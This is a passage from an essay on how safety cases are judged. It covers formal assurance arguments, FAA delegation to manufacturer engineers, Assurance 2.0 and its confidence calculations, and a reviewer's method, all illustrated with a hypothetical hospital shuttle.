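The rule means that if the safety claim is an appropriate one, and the system handles every hazard, then the system is safe. The machine then needs to know which hazards there are, and a further rule supplies them:

`good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES hazards = {H1, H2, H3}`

If the hazard analysis is a good document, H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. The machine cannot determine whether the document is good, so human reviewers read it and, if they approve, add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` to the system as an axiom. Rushby reports that PVS, a theorem prover from SRI, checked the whole argument in seconds and listed every `good_doc` axiom on which the conclusion depended. These axioms covered the choice of claim, the list of hazards and their severity, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the quality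 of the associated software.

The critic may then propose replacing the reviewers' approval with another rule. For example, a hazard analysis is good if a qualified team wrote it, covered every function of the vehicle, and had a second team check the result. A clerk could check those conditions. But somebody has to judge whether they are enough for a hospital campus, and whether a team counts as qualified if it has worked on railways for twenty years but has never seen an ambulance bay. The critic can write rules for that too, but the same questions arise about the new rules. This regress doesn't depend on any special theory of the human mind, only on the fact that a rule is general and the shuttle is a particular vehicle in a particular place.

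Downer describes something similar in real rules. Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, the manufacturer has to fire dead birds into it from a cannon while it runs at high speed. The birds must strike the engine where it is most vulnerable. For most modern engines, that is where the impact puts the most stress on the front edge of a fan blade, but the location can vary with the bird's weight and speed and the blade's shape, so the FAA published a page of considerations for determining it. The rules also set the bird's speed at 200 knots. The Airline Pilots Association pointed out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird does less harm, because at 200 knots more of the bird hits the blade at the worst angle. The pilots doubted that anyone had proved this. Downer concludes that compliance with a technical rule is always partly a matter of interpretation.

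The regress is harmless where people can agree about whether a rule applies. A proof checker follows rules, but nobody thinks we need an endless series of judges to confirm that it has followed them, because a rule of logic applies to the shapes of symbols, and two checkers, or two people, will agree about whether it fits. People do not agree in this way about whether the word "qualified" applies. They should reduce a question to something as plain as the shape of a symbol wherever they can.

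The regress also does not show how much judgement remains. Each new set of rules can replace a hard question with an easier one. Two reviewers, for example, are more likely to agree on whether a team examined every function than on whether the shuttle is safe. Rushby wants formalisation to make questions easier in this way. He proposes that people identify hazards and machines handle the parts that are large but simple, so that experts can spend their time where it is needed.

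A developer could also train a model on reviewers' past verdicts instead of writing rules. Someone would then have to judge the model rather than the shuttle, deciding whether its success on old cases is a reason to trust it with this case and whether to act on its output.

### Do prescriptive standards remove judgement?

Prescriptive standards seem to offer a simpler alternative. If an official list tells the developer exactly what to do, an inspector only has to confirm that the developer has done it.

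Rushby argues that a standard is the product of a "social process". A committee discusses what evidence would show that a certain kind of system is safe. In effect, it builds a generic safety case for all such systems, then publishes the list of evidence without the argument. A developer who follows the standard supplies that evidence for a particular system. On this view, the committee made the main judgements years earlier, when it wrote the standard.

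The DO-178C guidelines show how much a committee can decide. They sort software into levels by how bad the effects of a failure could be, and Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level, together with the number that somebody independent of the developers has to confirm:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independently confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
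| B | Hazardous or severe | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

It took a good deal of judgement to decide that level B could omit two of the 71 objectives and that the number needing independent confirmation could fall from 33 to 21, even though an inspector now needs little judgement to know that 69 objectives apply. Rushby says that committee meetings selected the objectives, partly by adapting earlier versions of the document.

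People who apply a standard must also use some judgement, as the bird test shows. Even the SCSC guidance on assurance cases, which authors, reviewers and assessors wrote by consensus, tells its users to rely on their own skill and judgement. That statement is accurate, but it comes from a publisher's disclaimer, so it is weak evidence.

Rushby's reply defeats the claim that standards remove judgement, but it does not show that the two approaches are equally good. Rushby accepts that a standard may have stronger collective support than a single safety case, because a committee can draw on decades of experience and many points of view. An experienced practitioner told him that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case, after probing minor details to show their diligence. But the committee has never seen the system in question, so its list may be too demanding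 in some places and too lenient in others. Rushby prefers safety cases in principle, and suggests that the community should review common patterns of argument so that a new case would not depend entirely on its own few readers. De Millo and colleagues had a similar hope in 1977 for widely shared software components. Such a review would only partly help with the shuttle, because few people have long experience of driverless vehicles in hospital grounds.

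### Judging on behalf of others

The argument so far would allow one competent engineer to judge the shuttle's safety case correctly alone, so it doesn't explain why the judgement has to be social. Rushby's contrast between safety and matters of aesthetics and morality gives this doubt some support. Reasonable people can differ about a painting, but a safety case rests on agreed evidence about a designed object. If its argument is sound, reasonable people ought to reach the same conclusion, and it should hardly matter who judges it.

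The word "agreed" matters there because, in Rushby's own formal example, the reviewers have to agree on each `good_doc` axiom before anyone is logically bound to accept the conclusion. Deciding what risk is acceptable is also partly a moral choice. The engineer's private verdict doesn't permit the hospital to run the shuttle or give patients a reason to rely on it, so somebody has to be entitled to decide for them.

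Downer's study shows what this involves in aviation. The FAA must confirm that each new airliner design meets its regulations, a process called type certification. In 1990 one of its officials told a conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". Shortages of money and staff are part of the reason, but Downer thinks the agency's lack of knowledge matters more. An internal review in 1989 found that FAA staff did not know the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to check compliance. They had delegated practically all of that work to the manufacturer.

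The FAA appoints employees of the manufacturer, usually with 15 to 20 years of experience, to oversee tests and calculations on its behalf. They are called Designated Engineering Representatives. According to figures Downer takes from Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), their number rose by 330 per cent between 1980 and 1992 in the FAA's two main branches, while the FAA's own certification staff grew by 31 per cent. By 1993, according to the office, the FAA delegated between 90 and 95 per cent of its regulatory activity.

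Downer argues that the FAA "assesses the people who build aeroplanes in lieu of assessing actual aeroplanes", which he calls second-order regulation. FAA staff may not be able to evaluate a new flight computer, but through constant contact with the engineers they can learn who is careful, whom colleagues respect, and whether people who ought to know have doubts about a design. He finds the same practice among other regulators. A British defence regulator said in a 1996 interview that one organisation could contain groups that you "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others perfectly fit for safety-critical work. An oil industry regulator asked contractors not to replace key staff without consulting him first.

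The evidence for extensive delegation is strong, since it comes from official reports. Downer's account of how regulators assess people relies more on interviews with engineers and officials than on records of particular decisions. The phrase "in lieu of" is also too strong, because engines must pass tests in which birds are fired into them, and an engine that broke apart would fail whatever anyone thought of its designers. Trust in people matters most where a test needs interpreting or where nobody at the FAA understands the technology.

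The arrangement has lasted. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) reported that the FAA delegated the vast majority of its safety certification activities to about 13,600 designees, though these included both engineers and the doctors who examine pilots. FAA's *Designee Management Policy* (2025) still sets out how to select, train, supervise and dismiss them.

Manufacturers pay the engineers who check their designs, and critics have long called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has come to control its own regulator. If they are right, the FAA does not really judge on behalf of passengers. The usual defence is that manufacturers want safe aircraft too. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the public lost confidence in the DC-10, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this defence credible but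 incomplete, because manufacturers also face commercial pressure, engineers are not the most impartial judges of systems they helped to build, and there would be little need for certification if everyone's interests matched. His better point is that the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the relationship.

The charge of capture assumes that the regulator is supposed to act for the public, so it does not refute the premise. It shows that "on behalf of others" describes a duty that institutions can fail to carry out. Shared norms can also fail the public. According to Downer, the FAA regards a safe aeroplane as one that does not crash, which makes it hard to argue for features that help people survive a crash, such as smoke hoods or backward-facing seats. Yet by common estimates about 80 per cent of American airline accidents are survivable.

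### Three readings of the thesis

"Acceptance rests on human judgement" can mean three things. On the descriptive reading, it describes how regulators and others in fact come to accept systems. On the epistemic reading, nobody could know that a system is acceptably safe without relying on judgement somewhere. On the constitutive reading, being safe is nothing more than being accepted by the right people.

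Downer's study and the British and Australian procedures for offshore safety cases support the descriptive reading, while premises 1 to 4 support the epistemic reading. Either reading could be true without the other. Regulators might use judgement to answer questions that calculation could settle, which would make judgement common but avoidable. Or an official might approve every safety case without reading it, so that acceptance involved no judgement even though knowing whether a system is safe still required it.

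Neither reading supports the constitutive one. A jury in a criminal trial reaches its verdict by judgement that no formula could replace, but whether the defendant committed the crime was already a fact before the jury sat down. Similarly, whether the shuttle's door will close on a patient's arm depends on the door. Downer reports that people in the industry generally accept that an aircraft can comply with all the rules, pass all its tests and still be dangerous. If being safe were the same as being accepted, they would be contradicting themselves. The constitutive reading also implies that a regulator that withdrew its acceptance after discovering a new hazard would not be correcting a mistake, because the system would have been safe until the withdrawal.

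Downer's remark that our standard of proof has to be social is about proof, not safety, though it can sound like the constitutive reading. In a later paper, Downer argues that official reliability calculations for new airliners cannot work in principle but do work in practice. This is a puzzle only if there is a real failure rate for the calculations to match.

The constitutive reading is right that a system is certified only because a body with authority has decided so. It is also right that "acceptably safe" is partly up to us, since people choose what level of risk is acceptable. If the hospital's regulator tightened the limit from one serious injury in ten years to one in a hundred years, the shuttle could stop being acceptably safe without any change to the vehicle. But changing the limit would not by itself change how many people the shuttle injures.

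## What formal argument settles and what it leaves to reviewers

Every safety case needs human judgement, but its authors can partly choose where. The most developed scheme for making that choice is Assurance 2.0, by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves. They ask whether its logic holds, how informative its evidence is, what doubts people have raised, and which remain.

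*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires justification to be "indefeasible", a term from the theory of knowledge meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. The paper uses this standard as a stopping rule, so developers and reviewers can stop once they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Someone still has to judge which surprises are credible. For the hospital shuttle, an ambulance reversing across its route is credible, while an escaped elephant is not.

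### Steps that software can check

Assurance 2.0 treats a safety case as a proof written in ordinary language. Rushby's earlier advice was to turn every step into a deduction by stating the missing premise. Assurance 2.0 gives that premise its own place in the diagram and calls it a "side-claim". If *W* is the side-claim, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the subclaims and *C* is the claim they support, each step has the form

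*W* AND *S*₁ AND … AND *S*ₙ IMPLIES *C*

Authors may use only five kinds of step. The table applies them to the shuttle, with invented details.

| Kind of step | In the shuttle's case | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes "at most one serious injury in 100 years on this route" | Whether "acceptably safe" should mean that here |
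| Decomposition splits a claim into parts | The design deals with each hazard on a list; the side-claim is that the list is complete | Whether the team searched for hazards well enough |
| Calculation works out one value from others | Speed, braking force and reaction time give the stopping distance | Whether the formula holds on wet leaves |
| Evidence incorporation states what the evidence is | The detector missed nobody in 30,000 recorded encounters | Whether the records are complete and come from the current software |
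| Substitution replaces one claim with another | The detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians on the route | Whether future encounters will resemble the recorded ones |

Clarissa, a software tool that Bloomfield and Rushby developed with Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas, checks that such an argument is valid. Because the form is so restricted, it mostly checks the diagram's shape. The claims must connect under a single top claim, and each branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption, a doubt someone has knowingly accepted, or a reference to another completed case.

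Clarissa does not interpret the claims. In this respect it does less than the theorem prover in Rushby's 2010 experiment, which worked with a formal list of hazards. If an author supported "the shuttle is acceptably safe" with "the shuttle is white", the step would pass Clarissa's checks because the diagram would have the right shape. Only a person who reads the written justification for the step can reject it.

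A reviewer's work is recorded only if they object. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, considered a box for reviewers to tick when they found a step sound, but decided that Clarissa should assume every step is sound until somebody attaches an objection, because an objection records the reason for the dissent. That reasoning is sensible, but the default makes a step that nobody read look the same as one that three experts read and approved. It should help if evaluators follow Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendation to finish with a "sentencing statement" that describes their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision.

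Software may eventually check a little more of a safety case's content. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby mention work in which a language model translates the claims into a formal notation and a logic program looks for inconsistencies. If the translation is right, this could catch a case that assumes dry roads in one place and year-round operation in another.

Authors can also reuse what Bloomfield and Rushby call "theories", which are ready-made arguments about a method such as a type of software test. The idea develops Rushby's earlier suggestion that the community review common patterns of argument. Reviewers of each case would still have to judge whether the theory suits the system and whether the author has applied it properly.

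### How much the evidence tells

Assurance 2.0 separates what the evidence is from what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby call the claim in the fourth row of the table "measured" and the one in the fifth "useful". They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. Of the parts it identified, the fuselage had the most holes per square foot (1.73) and the engine the fewest (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count covered only planes that had survived, which suggested that planes with badly damaged engines had not returned. The measurements were correct, but they supported adding armour to the engines rather than to the fuselage, where the holes were densest.

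To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. One comes from codebreaking work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the same war. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the evidence is irrelevant to the claim.

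Suppose *C* is the claim that the shuttle's detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and *E* is the 30,000 encounters without a miss. One reviewer gives *E* a probability of 0.95 if *C* is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on *C* after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the reviewer began with even odds, they are now 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 4.75/5.75, or about 0.83. A second reviewer agrees about everything except the 0.2, which they put at 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.58 and the probability to about 0.61.

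Both reviewers have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the recordings. If the recordings were a fair sample of what the shuttle will meet, the second figure could be no higher than about 0.05. A detector that missed exactly 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would have about that chance, (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss, and a worse detector would have a smaller chance. To put the second figure at 0.2, a reviewer has to think there is about a 16 per cent chance that the recordings were so easy that even a bad detector would have passed. To put it at 0.6, a reviewer has to think that chance is about 58 per cent. Nobody can calculate it from the recordings themselves, so reviewers have to find out whether the developer recorded at night, in the rain, and near the clinics where many people use wheelchairs.

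The starting point is a judgement too. A sceptic who began at 0.1 and accepted the ratio of 4.75 would finish at only 0.35.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could choose from a scale of words instead of giving exact numbers, with "neutral" standing for 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9. They also recommend using more than one measure, because each makes the assessor think about a different question. Another measure, from John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of *P*(*C* | *E*)/*P*(*C*), which compares the claim's probability after the evidence with its probability before. With base-10 logarithms, an expert who moves from neutral to confident scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". The first shuttle reviewer, who moved from 0.5 to 0.83, would score 0.22.

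Reviewers may be bad at judging probability. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most then said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a newer interpretation, that people were judging how well the description supported each statement and were good at it. This gives some reason to ask reviewers about support. It also means that a reviewer asked for a probability may answer a different question without noticing. Evidence from practice is not encouraging so far, because outside reviewers who tried confirmation measures, which quantify this kind of support, on a safety case for an AI model did not find the outputs directly useful.

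### Doubts on the record

Even when the evidence for a claim is good, someone may have overlooked an objection. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer or developer attaches any worry to the relevant part of the diagram. The worry can start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then has to investigate it and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a definite "defeater", a claim that would overturn part of the argument if true.

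Suppose a reviewer suspects that the shuttle's hazard list is incomplete and attaches a doubt to the side-claim that it is complete. Clarissa immediately marks the side-claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The reviewer visits the hospital, sees ambulances reversing across the route, and records this as a defeater. If the investigation confirms the hazard, the developer has to change the case and probably the shuttle or its route. If the ambulance bay is about to close, the developer can refute the defeater with evidence of the closure. The refuted defeater stays in the file as a comment, so the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

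Clarissa uses simple rules to track the consequences of defeaters, and gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. When a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported but not false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The software treats any defeater, if true, as damaging the part it points to, so people have to judge whether it really does. People also have to think of the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this to looking for hazards in a system, and leave search methods to a separate document.

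Developers cannot resolve every doubt. For example, more sensors may fail at once than the design allows for. Assurance 2.0 lets developers accept a residual doubt if its risk is below a threshold. Some doubts are negligible even in large numbers, but others that are minor individually could add up. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten code-analysis warnings that people had to check by hand might be acceptable, but not a hundred. The logical check can ignore these accepted doubts only because someone has estimated how likely each one is to matter, imagined the worst that could follow, and decided how much risk is small enough.

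### Why small doubts add up

So far we have treated the argument as either sound or not. A developer may also want to know how confident to be in it, for example when deciding whether a low-risk system needs another expensive round of testing. Deduction is little help here, because although true premises guarantee a true conclusion, a conclusion that depends on several highly probable premises may not be highly probable itself.

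Suppose the shuttle's top claim follows strictly from ten premises, and the reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the ten doubts, 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the reviewers can be at least 90 per cent confident in the claim. The probability that all ten premises are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, if they are independent, and 0.99 if they are all true or all false together. But without knowing how the premises are related, the reviewers can rely only on 0.90. To guarantee 0.99, they would need to be 99.9 per cent confident in each premise. With a hundred premises at 99 per cent, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

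These remaining doubts can dominate the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this:

*R* = *P*ok × *R*ok + (1 − *P*ok) × *R*¬ok

Here *P*ok is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*ok is the risk if it is, and *R*¬ok is the estimated risk without the argument. Suppose the shuttle's case implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury each year, while a shuttle without that assurance would have a 1 in 10 chance. With 99 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the figure in the case, and about 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

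Testing alone cannot remove the need for this kind of confidence. If we know nothing else about a system, running it for *n* hours without a failure gives only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. To support a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers already have 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no critical faults, which the safety case has to justify, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more.

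### A number for the whole argument

Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in the top claim by adding up doubts across the whole argument or multiplying the confidences. Both methods gave very low figures for any large case. Bloomfield and Rushby also pointed out that removing a whole branch of the argument, with its evidence, raised the calculated confidence, even though the remaining argument would no longer be deductive unless the branch had been redundant. In 2025 they stopped recommending these calculations for general use, and in December they published a replacement.

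The new method works from the bottom of the argument to the top:

1. Reviewers first settle the defeaters and judge that the argument is logically sound. An unsound case gets no number.
2. For each piece of evidence, assessors estimate the probability that the useful claim is true, given the measured claim. Experts also estimate the probability that each assumption is true.
3. Where a claim rests on one subclaim, the assessors multiply their confidence in the subclaim by their confidence in the side-claim, and reduce the result if the inference itself is uncertain. In one example, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.
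4. Where a claim rests on several subclaims, the assessors decide how these are related, choose a formula to match, and multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim.

All the numbers are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly the assessors believe something. The fourth step contains most of what is new. Bloomfield and Rushby use "concerns" to mean all the scenarios in which a claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some of the concerns, and confidence depends on the total probability of those that remain. The formula therefore depends on whether the subclaims eliminate the same concerns or different ones. The table gives the result for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

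| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional probabilities for the second and third | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part, equally important | Average | 0.85 |
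| Each covers a separate part, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Independent support for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three judgements can therefore produce anything from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on a further judgement about how the subclaims fit together. For more complex relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. They say that software cannot derive one from a safety argument, because the argument does not include those dependencies.

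The formulas are simple, but two of the method's own examples show that the results need careful interpretation. In the first, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessors are only 90 per cent confident in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough, and multiplying by that gives just under 90 per cent, which is less than the confidence from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but a second piece of favourable evidence should not lower confidence. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for that case would give 95 per cent.

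The second example errs in the other direction. An argument covers three situations: one hazard alone, another hazard alone, and everything else. They account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and the confidences in their subclaims are 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The average confidence, weighted by risk, is 90.5 per cent. That is a reasonable estimate of how much of the risk the argument has dealt with. But if these confidences are the probabilities that the three subclaims are true, the probability that all three are true cannot exceed 80 per cent, so 90.5 per cent is too high for a top claim that the shuttle copes with every situation on its route. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this departs from the usual logic. Their logical check requires every subclaim to be true, while their number measures the share of concerns removed.

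They also want people to use the number for modest purposes, such as comparing two arguments or finding a weak part in one. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the earlier method, states that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". That limit seems right for the new method too.

### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

The strongest criticism of such calculations came from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they studied twelve published methods and, by changing details in the inventors' own examples, showed that every method could produce implausible results. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results to working safety engineers. According to the abstract, proponents usually offered an example with a plausible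 answer and did not run experiments or study past cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to several of the counterexamples, including one in which a claim rests on twenty subclaims, nineteen with strong support and one with almost none. Most methods, including some of their own formulas, still give high confidence in the claim. They argue that in Assurance 2.0 reviewers would already have rejected the weak subclaim as untrue, so nobody would calculate a number. This answers the extreme case but not a milder one. If confidence is 99 per cent in nineteen subclaims and 70 per cent in the other, reviewers might well judge all twenty to be true, and a simple average gives 97.6 per cent. A manager who reads only that average would miss the weak subclaim, though it is visible in the individual figures.

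Another counterexample concerns how an author divides a claim. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent have an average of 72.5. If the author splits the first into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9, although nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and the smaller pieces would deserve less confidence individually. A better answer comes from their own formula, which keeps the result at 72.5 per cent if the ten pieces share the original subclaim's weight. But somebody must set the weights sensibly, and an author who wanted a higher number could set them badly.

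In the third counterexample, one published method gave about 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe, based on 85 per cent confidence that its hazard list was complete. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, and the result fell only to 86.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is absurd. Their method multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, here that the list is complete, so it gives 76.5 per cent in the original example and 0.009 per cent in the altered one, though they would reject the altered case as unsound before calculating anything.

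The figure of 0.009 per cent makes sense only as a measure of how much the argument supports its conclusion, not as the probability that the system is safe. If the shuttle's developer lost the hazard study, reviewers would lose their reason for believing that the shuttle was safe, but the shuttle would not become almost certain to hurt someone.

### Uncertain is different from false

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) start from this distinction in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. They build on Assurance 2.0 but object to how it handles side-claims, which Bloomfield and Rushby say have the same logical role as any other subclaim. Hafver and colleagues think that if the side-claim is true, the parent claim should take whatever value (true, false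 or uncertain) the subclaims give it. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim should be uncertain, whatever the subclaims' values.

The two schemes differ most clearly when the side-claim is true and a subclaim is false. The case would not pass under either, but Hafver and colleagues treat the parent claim as false, while Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as unsupported, because a false premise does not prove the conclusion false. The better answer depends on the step. If the shuttle's design fails to deal with one hazard on the list, the claim that it deals with all of them is false. But if the developer cannot produce the 30,000 recordings, the detector may still be excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby's is the safer general rule, although it gives reviewers less information in the shuttle example.

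Hafver and colleagues also avoid numbers, arguing that a reader cannot tell from a number how much knowledge supports it. They treat a claim as settled only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods were sound. Otherwise, reviewers may assume the claim only if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. Tests showed that it matched human experts who looked at the same pictures. But nobody had ruled out that experts would find more cracks by inspecting a structure in person, so the claim that the tool was as good as a physical inspection remained uncertain.

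Under this scheme, one uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain, and Hafver and colleagues say that nobody should accept such an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an argument if its remaining doubts posed little enough risk. Their position seems more workable, because some doubts about the future will always remain, but it relies more on the judgement of the person who decides which doubts are negligible. Hafver and colleagues say that they have not yet tested their method on real cases.

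### Whether formalisation has helped

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments and found twenty relevant papers. Few made explicit claims about the benefits of formalisation, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. He may have missed some papers, because he selected and read them alone and looked at only the first sixty results of the larger searches, but he was surveying the kinds of proposal that existed and did not need a complete count.

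He also pointed out that formality has drawbacks. Managers, operators and maintenance engineers need information from a safety case for as long as the system is in use, and many of them cannot read formal logic. In one of the papers, a research team generated safety arguments automatically from proofs, and the claims in the resulting diagrams were lines of symbols about variables in the code. The inventors of another scheme, which used temporal logic, warned that the aim was to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in that logic. Graydon also wrote that making a step deductive by changing "we looked for hazards adequately" to "we found all the hazards" would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

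Bloomfield and Rushby answer part of this well. Claims in Assurance 2.0 stay in ordinary language, so a maintenance engineer can read the shuttle's case. Bloomfield and Rushby would also agree that the induction has moved, because a side-claim is meant to put it where a reviewer will see it.

That is an argument that the method ought to help, whereas Graydon asked for evidence that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby point to one small but realistic worked example and say that others are in development. They also say that the practical use of defeaters needs further evaluation. They report that few participants in surveys and interviews about assurance cases showed much enthusiasm for numbers, and that some doubted whether a careful assessment could be "reduced to a number". Researchers could test the main claim directly by planting the same flaws in two versions of a safety case, one in ordinary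 prose and one in Assurance 2.0, and counting how many flaws reviewers found in each.

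## How reviewers reach a verdict and how reliable they are

Planting flaws in a safety case would test the reviewers as well as the notation. Reviewers also need a method. Kelly published one with four stages in 2007, and it is now part of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its form, checks that the author has explained enough, and then tries to defeat it. The working group added a step in which the reviewer audits the evidence.

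Kelly's stages run from the easiest to the hardest, and each depends on the ones before it. A reviewer who cannot complete a stage should usually stop and send the case back, because an argument that looks weak at the last stage may just be badly explained.

### The method applied to the shuttle

For example, the claim that the shuttle's detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians rests on 30,000 recorded encounters with no miss. The other details below are invented.

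The reviewer starts by identifying the claims, the evidence and the assumptions. This should be quick if the developer has drawn the argument in GSN, but in 300 pages of prose the claim may be on page 40, the recordings in an appendix, and the assumption that the shuttle never runs after dark in a footnote to the timetable. The reviewer also checks that the boxes in any diagram contain real claims. "Detector performance" is not a claim, because it cannot be true or false.

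The reviewer next checks the form of the argument, looking for circular reasoning, claims without support and evidence that supports no claim. Here, one lower claim, "the recorded encounters represent the route", has no support, and a certificate from the camera's supplier is not linked to any claim. These checks require no knowledge of shuttles, and software such as Clarissa can do many of them.

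In the third stage, which the standard calls "expressive sufficiency", the reviewer checks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to judge the argument. The reviewer sends this case back because they cannot tell what counts as a miss or an encounter. It is unclear whether the detector has missed a pedestrian if it sees them from two metres away, too late for the shuttle to stop. If the camera takes forty pictures of each person who crosses, and the developer counted every picture as an encounter, the 30,000 encounters involved only 750 crossings.

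If the developer replies that a miss means failing to detect someone in time to stop, and that each encounter is a separate crossing, the reviewer can then criticise the argument itself. The standard lists six ways that premises can fail to fully support a conclusion.

| Respect | What the reviewer asks | A possible problem in the shuttle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence cover everything in the claim? | The developer made no recordings in the rain |
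| Dependency | Are separate pieces of evidence really independent? | A simulation agrees with the recordings, but the developer built it from them |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too broad? | The claim applies only when fewer than three people are in view |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The developer cites its careful training procedure, which is only indirect evidence of a low miss rate |
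| Relevance | Is the evidence about this system? | The recordings come from an earlier version of the detector |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence matter? | One miss in the recordings would undermine the claim |

The clean record only just supports the claim at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so a single error could undermine it. Suppose somebody checks the recordings again and finds one miss. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would have about a 20 per cent chance of recording no more than one miss. At 95 per cent confidence, the evidence would then support only a miss rate below about 1 in 6,300. To restore the original claim, the developer would need roughly 17,400 more encounters without a miss.

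To audit the evidence, the reviewer opens the files and checks that the recordings exist and show what the developer claims. They also consider how many mistakes the files contain, and whether competent people produced and checked them. Here they discover that the shuttle starts recording only when the detector reports a person. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no recording, so even a bad detector could produce a clean record. The written argument contained no sign of this, so a reviewer who judged only the document, as HSE's offshore inspectors do, might never find the problem.

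The reviewer may also know facts that the author left out. The standard distinguishes two uses for them. A rebuttal supports the opposite of a claim. An incident report showing that the shuttle had failed to detect a porter in March would be a rebuttal. An undercutting objection challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion, without disputing the premises. For example, a driver doing 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit, until somebody points out that the road is private. The discovery about the recordings is an undercutting objection, because the developer does have 30,000 recordings without a miss.

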